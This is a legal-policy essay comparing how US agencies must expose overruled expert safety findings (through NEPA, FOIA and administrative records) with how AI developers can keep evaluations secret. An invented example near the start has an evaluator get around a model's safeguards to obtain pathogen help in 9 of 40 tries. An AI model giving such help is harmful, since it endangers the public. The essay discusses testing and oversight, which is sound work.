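# Public Records, Trade Secrecy and the Exposure of Overruled Safety Analysis: Government Agencies and AI Developers Compared

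## What is an overruled safety analysis, and what would it take to expose one?

An overruled safety analysis is a finding of risk by an organisation's own specialists that the people in charge rejected, softened or left out of their decision. Both government agencies and companies produce such findings, but in the United States an outsider's chance of reading one depends heavily on who employed the specialist. Federal agencies must publish certain studies, release documents on request and file their papers in court when someone sues. AI developers have no such general duty, and trade-secret law helps them keep their test results private.

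### A hypothetical pair

Both of these cases are invented.

A biologist at a federal agency reviews a proposed mine on public land and warns in a memo that pumping out groundwater will probably dry up the springs where a rare fish lives. The agency's director prefers a consultant's model, in which the springs survive, and approves the mine.

An evaluator at an AI company runs an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, on a model due for release. In 9 of 40 attempts the evaluator gets past the safeguards and obtains usable help with making a pathogen. The evaluator recommends a delay. A vice-president thinks the test unrealistic and releases the model on schedule. (Tests like this one are now standard advice: the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the UK government commissioned, lists them among its recommended practices, according to IISD's *Expert Report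 Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.)

Neither manager has necessarily done anything wrong. A manager may hold evidence that the specialist lacked, or two experts may disagree, and somebody has to choose between them. US courts accept this. In the 1989 Supreme Court case *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, opponents of a dam relied on a memo by two scientists at Oregon's fish and wildlife department, who estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young chinook salmon by 60 to 80%. The Army Corps of Engineers, which was building the dam, accepted the biological reasoning but thought the concern exaggerated. The department's scientists had since lowered their estimate to 30 to 40%, and the Corps expected the dam to warm the river by at most 0.6 degrees, in only three months of the year it studied.

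The Court sided with the Corps, holding that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive. Judges must still read the record carefully and confirm that the agency made a reasoned decision. The two scientists worked for the state, so the Corps was not overruling its own staff. But the principle seems to protect the director of the imaginary agency too, provided that the consultant is competent and the model reasonable. It would give less protection to a director whom no expert supported.

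So the case for exposure holds even if the specialist was wrong. The salmon estimate, for example, fell by roughly half when it was re-examined. Reading both the finding and the reply to it lets people judge the manager's choice, which they can't do if they see only that a mine was approved or a model released.

### Four things that might come out

"Disclosure" can mean several different things in these cases.

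| What comes out | The agency | The AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision | The director approved the mine | The company released the model |
| The analysis behind it | The biologist's memo, the consultant's model | The test results, including 9 successes in 40 |
| The fact of internal disagreement | The agency's own biologist expected the springs to dry up | The company's own evaluator advised a delay |
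| The reasons for overruling | Why the director trusted the consultant | Why the vice-president thought the test unrealistic |

Most disclosure duties cover only the decision or the analysis. The best-known American example is the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), or NEPA, cited here as amended to July 2025. Before a federal agency takes an action with reasonably foreseeable significant effects on the environment, it must issue an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed study of those effects, the unavoidable harm if the project went ahead, and feasible alternatives. The agency must also obtain comments from any other federal agency (a "comment agency") that has legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them. The public can get the statement along with the comments of the agencies that set environmental standards.

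Disagreement between agencies therefore tends to show. Disagreement inside the agency that writes the statement may not. Agencies must ensure the scientific integrity of the analysis, but the section of NEPA that requires the statement contains no duty to report that a staff biologist objected. The imaginary agency could print the consultant's model, leave the memo in a drawer and publish a study in which each sentence was accurate. (Whether the study would survive a lawsuit is a separate matter.)

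The company's nearest equivalent is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report selected tests and safeguards. The 9 successes in 40 might appear in it, but the advice to delay the release has no obvious place there.

Occasionally the reverse happens, and the disagreement becomes public while the analysis stays secret. This happened under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. One exemption covers the deliberative process privilege, which lets the government withhold advice and drafts that preceded a decision. Supporters of the privilege argue that officials will not write candidly to each other if every remark could be published.

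The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States Fish and Wildlife Service et al. v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021) arose from a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed for structures that draw in water to cool industrial equipment, trapping and killing fish in the process. The law required the EPA to consult two wildlife agencies. In December 2013, staff at both agencies finished draft opinions concluding that the rule was likely to jeopardise protected species. Their superiors decided that "more work needed to be done", so they set the drafts aside without approving them or sending them to the EPA, and continued the consultation. In March 2014, the EPA sent the agencies a considerably different rule. They found no jeopardy to protected species, and the EPA issued the rule the same day.

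The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts under FOIA. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the privilege covered them, even though they were the agencies' last statement on the 2013 version. Readers of the judgment can still learn that the staff had found jeopardy and, in six words, why their superiors held the finding back, but not the biological analysis behind the finding.

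The case also shows that it can be hard to say whether an analysis was "overruled". The staff's superiors wanted a firmer idea of what the EPA was proposing, and none of them declared the staff wrong. The later finding of no jeopardy concerned a different version of the rule. By the Sierra Club's account, the staff had more or less won, because the EPA changed its rule once it knew that an unfavorable opinion was coming. Without the drafts, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a warning was suppressed or acted on.

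Few procedures record both a disagreement and the reasons for overruling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has one. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), an employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues who know the subject reviews it, then a senior manager decides and must give the employee the decision and the rationale. The employee can then appeal. The agency's weekly report summarizes only publicly available cases, so the public sees less than the employee does.

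The programme is also small. Staff use it and a sister process for positions still under review about ten times a year or fewer in total, compared with thousands of agency decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and began to rank each dispute by its importance for safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes matter little for safety and that reviews will be as thorough as before. He may be right, but the two pilots he cited, which averaged 7.5 business days, both tested the sister process, so they are weak evidence of how a panel will handle a hard dispute over a settled position.

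The EPA's January 2025 scientific integrity policy, which updated one from 2012, also included a process for staff to submit differing scientific opinions, according to *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* (2025) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the policy's removal. By August the agency had scrapped that version, Bravender and Reilly reported in *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* (2025).

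### Four conditions for outside use

Even a finding that escapes the building may do nothing. For outsiders to use it, four conditions have to hold:

1. Someone wrote the analysis down.
2. Outsiders can get it.
3. They get it in time.
4. Some forum makes it count, whether a court, a legislature, a regulator or the press.

The first can go unmet because FOIA covers only records. If a biologist raises the springs only in a meeting, there is nothing to request. And if the argument for the deliberative process privilege is correct, the prospect of exposure leads some people not to put their warnings in writing.

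If an agency refuses to release a document, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023) explains that the agency must justify the withholding and that judges owe its view no deference. During the suit, agencies commonly produce a Vaughn index, which lists the withheld records and the exemption claimed for each. Even a requester who loses may therefore learn that a memo exists, who wrote it and when. Nobody outside the AI company has a comparable way to learn that the evaluator's report exists.

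Many requests fail because the records come too late. An agency has twenty working days to decide what it will release and withhold, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, and the documents can follow later. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies often miss the deadline because they receive so many requests. Lateness can also weaken a finding once it arrives. In the Oregon case, the scientists wrote their memo in February 1985, but the Corps received no copy until after the opponents had sued that October, and the U.S. Supreme Court counted the scientists' silence against the seriousness of their concern. The effect of a delay also depends on the harm. A mine takes years to dig, so a memo made public six months after the approval might still save the springs, whereas the misuse that the evaluator feared could begin on the day of release.

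Agencies are most exposed on the last condition. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make decisions, a court can set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges review the action on the administrative record, meaning the documents that were before the agency when it decided. For rulemaking, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that this record contain whatever the responsible staff considered, and that agencies not exclude a document because the reviewer disagreed with its analysis. This advice is not binding, and it lets agencies leave out privileged material, which might well include the biologist's memo. Still, an agency that ignores its own experts can lose in court, as a federal land agency did over its grazing rules.

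### Why the same laws do not reach a company

FOIA and the Administrative Procedure Act bind agencies. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2025) defines an agency as an authority of the Government of the United States and counts a corporation as a "person". The Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs* (2023) lists private businesses among the bodies whose records FOIA does not cover. Since "any person" may file a request, the AI company can request the biologist's memo, but the biologist's agency cannot use FOIA to request the evaluator's report.

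The Administrative Procedure Act is also limited to agencies. Its definition of "agency action" includes rules, orders, licences, sanctions and failures to act. This covers an agency's approval of a mine but not a developer's release of a model, so the vice-president's choice creates no administrative record and no court can review it under that Act. NEPA also places its duties on federal agencies.

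A company's papers can become agency records if an agency obtains and controls them. FOIA's Exemption 4 then allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, a wider class that need not meet the definition of a trade secret.

That definition is broad enough already. The federal version, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information that pass a test which the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, splits into three elements:

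- The information is actually secret: people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

The evaluator's report could plausibly qualify as a trade secret. The company restricts who can open it, and a rival might pay to know which safeguards failed and how the evaluator got around them. The bare fact that the evaluator advised a delay is less likely to qualify, because it is less clear what a competitor would gain from knowing it. The definition does not depend on whether the information concerns a danger to other people.

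Some AI statutes require publication. One is California's SB 53, which applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and identifies them by the computing power they use. For information these laws don't require companies to publish, the public depends on the company's system card or on an insider who discloses it. Under the U.S. Code, a person who learns a trade secret under a duty of secrecy and discloses it without consent has misappropriated it. An evaluator who hands the report to a journalist could therefore face a legal claim from the company unless a whistleblower protection applies.

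## How do environmental impact statements and public comment make analysts' findings public?

The environmental impact statement (EIS) process reveals the views of biologists at other agencies better than those of biologists at the lead agency, which is in charge of the statement.

From 1978, most of the detailed rules for environmental impact statements came from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office. CEQ has since withdrawn them, and agencies now write their own. The CEQ procedure still matters because it produced most of the existing statements and agencies have kept parts of it.

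### The classic procedure, step by step

Under the 1978 rules, the agency in the mine example starts with scoping. It announces the study in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and asks what the study should cover. A wildlife agency or a fishing club can ask about the springs. At this point outsiders can see the proposal but hardly any analysis. According to *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, a critical study of how the process treats citizens, the team that will write the statement decides which suggestions to follow, generally with no outside accountability.

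Next the agency publishes a draft EIS. Anyone can now read the consultant's groundwater model, including outside hydrologists qualified to judge it. The staff biologist's memo appears only if the team writing the EIS used it. Sometimes that team works for a consultant or the company seeking the permit, and the agency reviews and adopts its text.

The public then has at least 45 days to comment, and other agencies comment too. A federal hydrologist, a state biologist or a retired geologist who lives nearby can contradict the consultant in a signed letter. Some agencies also hold hearings. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Comment on Environmental Impact Statements* (1971) pointed out that this testimony enters the administrative record, where a judge can later use it.

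The agency then answers the comments and publishes a final EIS. The 1978 rules required the final EIS to discuss any responsible opposing view that the draft had not adequately covered, and to give the agency's response. This step comes closest to publishing the reasons for overruling a specialist. If the federal hydrologist wrote that the springs would dry up, the agency has to explain why it prefers the consultant's conclusion. The rule helps the staff biologist less, because outsiders can't object to the omission of a view they have never heard of.

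At least 30 days later the agency issues a record of decision, in which an official announces and explains the choice. Under the 1978 rules the official also had to name the best alternative for the environment, even when choosing a different one. The official may approve the mine even after reading that the springs will dry up, because NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose harm but doesn't forbid them to cause it.

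### Why another agency's letter is hard to bury

Section 102(2)(C) of NEPA requires federal agencies to consult expert agencies and gives the public access to "the comments and views of the appropriate Federal, State, and local agencies" that set and enforce environmental standards. Macbeth's *The National Environmental Policy Act After Five Years* (1975) explained that most federal agencies lacked environmental expertise or concern, and that Congress wanted to guard against their "parochialism".

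Section 309 of the Clean Air Act also requires the EPA to review other agencies' impact statements, comment in writing and publish the comments. If the EPA finds a project unsatisfactory for public health, welfare or the environment, it must publish that finding and refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), according to a summary by the law firm Bracewell (2026).

The director in the mining case decides whether to release the biologist's memo outside the agency, but has no authority over the EPA's staff. The director can also claim the deliberative process privilege for the memo, whereas the EPA has to publish its letter. If the lead agency ignores the letter, a judge may count that against the agency.

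Agencies can still settle a disagreement before anyone writes a public letter. The EPA's policy is to join other agencies' studies early and resolve its concerns as soon as possible. This may well produce better projects, but it leaves outsiders less to read. And when agencies comment on each other's draft regulations through the White House budget office, the whole exchange stays confidential, according to a June 2026 guide for reviewers (EPA, 2026).

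### Westway and the striped bass

Westway was a 1970s plan to replace Manhattan's West Side Highway with a mostly underground road and fill in part of the Hudson River. It called for 242 acres of landfill and would have cost about $2 billion, according to *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (Cardamone, 1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New York.

*Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (Kearse, 1983), an earlier ruling from the same court, recounts that consultants for the project surveyed the fish in 1973 and found hardly any. The Federal Highway Administration and the state's transportation department relied on that survey in their 1974 draft EIS. The National Marine Fisheries Service replied that the draft lacked the information needed to judge the effects. No one surveyed the fish again before the final EIS of January 1977, which described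 the water between the old piers as "biologically impoverished". An appended report described it as a "biological wasteland". The Highway Administration approved the funding on the same day as the final EIS.

The landfill also needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Fisheries Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the EPA all objected. The project's staff answered with several hundred pages, dismissing the EPA's position as "fundamentally biased and prejudged". But in December 1978 the EPA persuaded the state to commission another survey. The new consultants sampled from April 1979 to April 1980 and found significant numbers of fish. The 1973 team had sampled at the wrong time of year and with poor technique. Employees of the project and the Highway Administration later testified that they had known this before the new data came in.

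A Corps engineer reviewing the permit asked for the data in late 1979 and early 1980, but the project refused because the Corps might have to release them under FOIA. In June 1980 the project handed over a progress report that stopped at November 1979, although fish numbers had mostly peaked between October and April. The Corps and the three agencies received the first full volume that September. By then lawyers for the Sierra Club had obtained some interim data and were demanding a new impact statement.

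The agencies that commented on the project kept objecting until the head of the Corps approved the permit in February 1981, and then they declined to appeal any higher. The Fisheries Service said it lacked a "firm conviction" that the damage would be severe and irreversible. The Sierra Club and other groups sued in March.

The trial judge, Thomas Griesa, found that young striped bass gathered between the piers in winter, and that the Hudson supplied 18 to 32% of the striped bass in the nearby coastal waters. In 1982 he cancelled the permit, faulting the Corps for relying on the 1977 statement despite the three agencies' warnings and for not publishing their views. The appeals court largely agreed. Officials at the Highway Administration had testified that they couldn't recall whether they had reviewed the Fisheries Service's criticisms, and that they might have ignored them as unimportant.

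For the Corps's second attempt, the Secretary of the Army allowed one winter of new study, although experts at a workshop had recommended 17 months. In a draft supplement to the EIS, published in May 1984, the Corps predicted a "significant adverse impact" on the Hudson's striped bass. In the final version that November, it predicted only "minor impacts", although it had collected no new data in between, and it denied having changed its position. The appeals court rejected the supplement in September 1985, and Cardamone wrote, "A change in something from yesterday to today creates doubt". The court lifted Griesa's permanent ban on construction, so the Corps could in theory have tried a third time, but New York abandoned Westway later that month.

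The expert agencies were certainly right that nobody had studied the fish properly. It is less clear how much harm the landfill would have done, since experts at a second workshop, in 1983, agreed that science could not yet determine it. Eight years also passed between the Fisheries Service's first comment and a ruling that stopped the landfill. The ruling came in time only because the Corps had not issued its permit until 1981.

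### The "hard look", before and after *Seven County*

Judges review an EIS by asking whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. The test is less strict than that phrase suggests because, as Kearse described it, a court must accept an EIS if the agency compiled adequate information, analysed it reasonably, did not ignore pertinent data and disclosed the results to the public.

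Comments matter to this test because they help show what the agency ignored. Kearse quoted a 1973 ruling that when experts or "sister agencies" raise conflicting data or opinions, their comments "may not simply be ignored", and the agency must give them a reasoned, good-faith analysis. The agency need not agree with them. The 1985 Westway judges thought Griesa had gone too far in requiring the Corps to adopt the fishery agencies' views. In a 1991 case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a lead agency need not follow the EPA's comments "slavishly" and only has to take them seriously. The EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), now quotes that line to staff in *Clean Air Act Section 309 and National Environmental Policy Act Section 102(2)(C)*.

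Printing its critics' views can also help an agency in court. Under another precedent that Kearse quoted, a judge should not try to settle a scientific dispute if the EIS sets out responsible opposing views and the agency's own conclusion has a substantial basis in fact. An agency that hides the disagreement loses some of that protection.

Under NEPA alone, the Corps could have admitted that Westway would hurt the bass and approved the project anyway. But the Clean Water Act prohibited a permit for landfill that would do significant harm to aquatic life, so whether the Corps called the harm "significant" or "minor" determined whether it could issue the permit. A published finding is much more useful to opponents when another law attaches a consequence to it.

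In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions in its environmental review, which it called a "course correction". The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The Court complained that fear of lawsuits was leading agencies to write longer statements and take more time over them. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, such as the extra oil wells that a railway might encourage.

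*Seven County* probably would not have saved the 1977 Westway statement, because courts defer only to reasonable conclusions and the claims about the fish had no factual basis. The 1984 supplement is a closer case, but Cardamone was already applying a deferential test and found the Corps' explanation too implausible to pass as a difference of expert opinion. The decision is more of a problem for commenters who want an agency to study a subject it left out. They can still get their letter published, but they have a weaker case if the agency answers that the subject is outside its review.

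### The rules withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) removed its regulations implementing the National Environmental Policy Act, effective April 2025. President Carter had ordered CEQ to write binding rules in 1977, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and CEQ concluded that it no longer had the authority to keep the rules. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on January 8, 2026. CEQ had received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

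NEPA itself still requires agencies to prepare an impact statement, consult expert agencies and give the public access to comments from the agencies that set standards. The government-wide requirements to circulate a draft, allow 45 days for comment and discuss responsible opposing views came from the regulations. Courts had already made something like the duty to discuss opposing views part of the hard-look test, so part of that duty may survive in case law. Practice on circulating drafts and allowing time for comment now depends on the agency.

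The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, withdrew more than 80% of its NEPA regulations in a final rule that took effect on February 24, 2026, according to E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs*. Most of its procedures are now in a handbook, which Interior can change more quickly than a regulation. Its bureaus must invite public comment when they announce that they will prepare an EIS, but they no longer have to publish a draft or take comments on one.

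In its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Department of the Interior argues that requiring public comment on every draft environmental impact statement would go beyond the statute and could make deadlines harder to meet. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for these statements and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. The same law required public comment only at the initial announcement. Interior agrees that comments can improve decisions, and its bureaus may still ask for them. It lists several recent cases in which they did, but describes them as environmental assessments, the shorter studies that agencies normally write when they expect no significant effects. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a bureau will ask for comments on a large and controversial mine.

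Critics think Interior has misread the law. In *Earthjustice Comments on National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, Hasselman (2025) argued for the environmental law firm Earthjustice that Congress had accepted the old rules by spending decades passing laws that relied on them. A 2015 infrastructure law, for example, set comment periods of 45 to 60 days for draft statements, which makes little sense unless agencies publish drafts. Hasselman also read *Seven County* as correcting the courts, not as permitting agencies to drop their procedures, and cited research on how often comments change projects. But Earthjustice concedes that NEPA's text contains "relatively little explicit direction" on public comment, and on that narrow point Interior's reading looks strong.

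The loss of compulsory drafts is serious for anyone trying to find an overruled analysis. Outsiders caught the Corps' switch from "significant" to "minor" because they could compare two published versions. Under Interior's handbook, a bureau may issue a supplement to an EIS without circulating it for public input. If a bureau publishes only a final EIS, comments may also come too late to influence the decision.

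Other agencies differ. Staff guidance at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission still required a draft EIS when Hasselman wrote in August 2025. In January 2026, CEQ listed the new procedures of the Army Corps and the energy and agriculture departments as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers public comments.

The EPA has also narrowed its comment letters. In the June 2026 memo, Fotouhi told staff to tie each comment to a statute the EPA administers, to avoid broad policy preferences, and not to ask for more analysis of "hypothetical impacts" that break no law. The memo describes written comment as a duty under section 309 but also asserts that the EPA may choose not to comment on an action. The memo is guidance, so the EPA can depart from it.

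In a press release on the same day, the EPA (2026) blamed earlier letters for years of delay and higher costs to taxpayers. In its example, a sixteen-page letter about a coal mine covered climate change, noise and the social cost of greenhouse gases. Some of those subjects are well outside the EPA's usual expertise. The memo should still allow a warning like the one about Westway, because it lists damage to wetlands and changes to habitat among the proper subjects. It also lists falling groundwater, so it should allow a warning about the imaginary springs too.

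The published letter may not reflect what every EPA specialist thought. Under the EPA guide, one lead reviewer collects the specialists' comments and tries to resolve any disagreement with them. If that fails, senior managers take over, and the official who signs the letter makes the final decision. The specialists' original comments stay in the project file, along with the lead reviewer's notes on how the dispute ended. The guide does not require the EPA to publish that file, so an outsider would probably have to file a FOIA request to see it.

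## What must an agency include in the administrative record, and what may it leave out?

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision in court, the agency must file its administrative record, which can contain findings that never appeared in an impact statement. But the agency assembles the record itself, and two federal appeals courts let it leave out most internal advice, normally without listing what it left out.

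### Why contrary evidence in the record has legal force

The Administrative Procedure Act's section on judicial review, *Scope of review* (U.S. Code, 2011), requires judges applying the arbitrary-or-capricious test to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". The section doesn't define "the whole record", but the Supreme Court supplied much of its meaning in three cases.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a public park without making formal findings. The Court held that judges must review such a decision on the full record that was before the Secretary at the time, as Judge Berzon recounts in the Ninth Circuit's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024). Because there were no findings, the trial judge could also call the officials to testify about the choice. When officials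 have recorded their findings, a challenger who wants to question them must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a challenge to a federal official's refusal to charter a bank. It told the trial judge to work from the existing record, with testimony from the agency about its reasons if necessary, rather than try the question afresh. The agency therefore can't strengthen its case afterward, and challengers can't normally bring in new facts or demand the agency's files. If a biologist's warning is missing from the record, the judge will probably never read it.

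*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) arose when an agency repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The ruling requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. The decision fails judicial review if that explanation "runs counter to the evidence before the agency", a line the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross* (2019). Courts also judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

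Together these rules can make an overruled analysis a ground for cancelling the decision. Suppose the director who approved the imaginary mine wrote that nothing suggested the springs would dry up, but the record contains the biologist's memo, with well measurements. The challengers' lawyers can cite the memo, and a judge who compares it with the director's explanation may well cancel the approval. A court struck down a US land agency's grazing rules partly for this reason.

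If the director had explained why the consultant's model was better, the approval would probably survive. In *Blue Mountains*, the U.S. Forest Service approved logging around a lake in Oregon to remove trees with root rot. An outside expert, Chad Hanson, warned that logging would probably spread the disease. The Forest Service reviewed his opinion and concluded that the overall evidence weighed against it, and the judges accepted that conclusion.

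Outsiders also have to submit their evidence to the agency in time. Oceana, an ocean conservation group, argued in court that the National Marine Fisheries Service had ignored a 2009 study on using video cameras to monitor fishing boats. Oceana had apparently not mentioned the study in its comments on the proposed rule, so the D.C. Circuit held that the Fisheries Service had no duty to address it.

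### What counts as "considered"

Courts define the administrative record as everything the agency's decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered", including evidence against the agency's position. But the agency's staff and lawyers choose the documents, and judges presume they chose properly. Challengers in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit need "clear evidence" to rebut that presumption.

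The word "considered" can also limit what belongs in the record. In *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross*, a separate case from 2018 about a plan to protect the dusky shark, Oceana asked for several kinds of missing material, including studies. Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sorted the studies by how the impact statement had used them. The Fisheries Service had to add studies it had cited to support factual claims and studies that appeared only in the reference lists. It could leave out reports it had merely recommended as further reading.

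Oceana also wanted the raw catch data from ships' logbooks and onboard observers, which the Fisheries Service had used to produce the tables in the impact statement. Cooper refused because staff could have added up the figures before the decision-makers saw them, and Oceana had no concrete evidence that the decision-makers had looked at anything but the totals.

By the same logic, a memo that went no higher than a middle manager might not count as "considered". The Administrative Conference's advice for rulemaking is broader, since it would include what the responsible staff considered. Cooper's approach also gives an agency a slightly perverse incentive not to cite a study, since outsiders would then find it harder to prove that the agency considered it.

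An agency can also leave documents out of the record by restarting its review, so a warning from an earlier review can be left out unless someone repeats it. The Forest Service first approved the Oregon logging in 2015 and withdrew that decision after a judge blocked it. It approved the project again in 2017, withdrew that decision too, and issued a third in 2020. The record for the first lawsuit contained more than 2,000 pages that were missing from the new record. The Ninth Circuit let the Forest Service leave them out because the agency had formally restarted its environmental review in 2019 and said it had included the older documents it used.

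### Completing the record and adding to it

Lawyers often use "supplementing the record" for two different requests. A challenger may ask the court to complete the record by adding a document that the agency considered but left out. Or the challenger may ask the court to look at material that was never before the agency, which is supplementation in the strict sense.

To complete the record, a challenger has to identify specific documents and give concrete, non-speculative reasons to think that the decision-makers considered them. Judges have occasionally helped with the search. In a 1975 case, the D.C. Circuit sent a dispute back so that the challengers could use limited discovery to find out whether the EPA had withheld documents that belonged in the record, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train*. (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in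 which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.)

Supplementation is supposed to be rare. Courts in Washington allow it in three situations:

- The agency "deliberately or negligently" left out documents that might have counted against it.
- The judge needs background information to tell whether the agency considered all the relevant factors.
- The agency explained itself so poorly that the judge can't review the decision.

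The Ninth Circuit has a similar list, which also covers documents the agency relied on but left out, explanations of technical subjects, and bad faith.

The ground about adverse documents could cover an overruled analysis, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit required challengers who use it to show bad faith, which leaves the word "negligently" with little effect. Some lawyers would go further and close this route. Gavoor (2018), a legal scholar, argued that courts should get the whole record through completion and that supplementation is an improper way to add documents to it.

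### Bad faith and the census

Every federal appeals court recognises the bad-faith exception from *Overton Park*, but the "overwhelming majority" of courts have declined to apply it, according to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*. The most famous case in which a court applied it concerned the 2020 census.

In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the census. Census Bureau staff had advised against it because they expected fewer people to respond and thought existing government records would give more accurate data. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The administrative record the government filed in June 2018 included a letter from the Justice Department requesting the question.

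In *State of New York v. United States Department of Commerce*, the challengers argued that documents were missing from the administrative record. Judge Jesse Furman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered the government to complete it, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. Furman also found a "strong showing" of pretext or bad faith and authorised discovery beyond the record.

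In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Furman had ordered this discovery too early, but that the added documents ultimately justified it. The evidence suggested that Ross had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The Court called the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. The 2020 census went ahead without the question.

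Ross won, however, on the substance of the staff's advice. Five justices held that the evidence supported his decision and that he could reasonably put the value of the answers above the risk of a lower response rate. The Court ruled against the question because Ross had concealed his real reason for it, which the documents missing from the first record helped to show. Gavoor and Platt (2020) trace the Court's approach back to *Overton Park*. This approach gives overruled specialists only limited help, since a manager who honestly disagrees with the staff is not acting on a pretext.

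### The dispute over deliberative documents

The hardest question is whether "the whole record" includes drafts, recommendations and emails in which officials argued about what to do. These documents are the most likely to contain dissent, and the deliberative process privilege protects them.

The leading answer comes from Oceana's lawsuit over bycatch, the fish that crews catch and don't keep. In 2015 the Fisheries Service issued a rule on how to estimate bycatch in the Northeast. When Oceana sued, the agency filed a record and a privilege log, a list of withheld documents and the grounds for withholding them. It later filed a revised log without the entries for 21 documents, which it said it had listed by accident. *Oceana, Inc. v. Pritzker*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reports that the agency also told the court it had initially left about 5,000 documents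 out of the record. Although documents were known to be missing, the judge refused in 2016 to order a log.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in 2019. It reasoned that judges assess a decision by the agency's stated reasons, so internal deliberations are "immaterial" unless there is bad faith. A party in a lawsuit has to log only documents that the other side could otherwise have obtained, and nobody is entitled to immaterial ones. The agency only has to certify that its record is complete. A judge may look further if, for example, redactions seem to hide facts that appear nowhere else in the record, or a challenger makes a "substantial showing" that the record is incomplete.

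The Ninth Circuit adopted the same rule in *Blue Mountains* in July 2023. It softened the opinion slightly in April 2024, adding that judges can review whether a document is deliberative and may order a log "in appropriate circumstances". The first version had mentioned only bad faith or improper behaviour. The court also added a footnote stating that the privilege doesn't cover facts on which the agency relied.

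The original ruling affected another case within two weeks. In *Xerces Society for Invertebrate Conservation v. Shea* (2023), two conservation groups challenged a federal programme that sprays pesticides on grasshoppers across 17 western states. They complained that the main record contained no emails between agency employees, and argued that having very few documents about two meetings with another agency suggested some emails were missing. Judge Hernández called this speculation. The groups had not named any particular deliberative document that belonged in the record, so they got neither the emails nor a log.

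### Judge Berzon's objection

The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Blue Mountains*. Judge Berzon, joined by three colleagues, wrote a statement objecting that the ruling lets agencies "sanitize the record" and is likely to reduce many court reviews to "a charade". The statement has no legal force, but it is the most detailed case against the rule.

Berzon's most practical objection is that challengers must name the documents an agency wrongly withheld, but without a log they are unlikely to know those documents exist. Honest mistakes would also go unnoticed. In a 2022 case over a lithium mine in Nevada, the Bureau of Land Management had assumed that anything its staff hadn't put in the case file was deliberative. Neither the agency nor its lawyers had checked the 6,000 to 8,000 emails they left out. The error was discovered only because the judge ordered a log.

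Berzon also thought the panel had misread *Overton Park*. That case warned against probing officials' minds through testimony after the decision, whereas a memo on the director's desk already existed when the director decided. The Ninth Circuit had used such papers before. In a 2011 airport runway case, for instance, it considered emails in which staff at the aviation regulator raised concerns about the project.

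The comparison with FOIA is also awkward for the agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act calls for the "whole" record, yet someone suing over the decision itself may learn less than someone suing under FOIA, who usually gets a Vaughn index. Challengers can file a FOIA request first, but they may run out of time to sue while they wait. In *Blue Mountains*, the group gave the trial court 1,200 pages obtained through FOIA, but the court still refused to complete the record, partly because the group hadn't explained why particular documents belonged in it.

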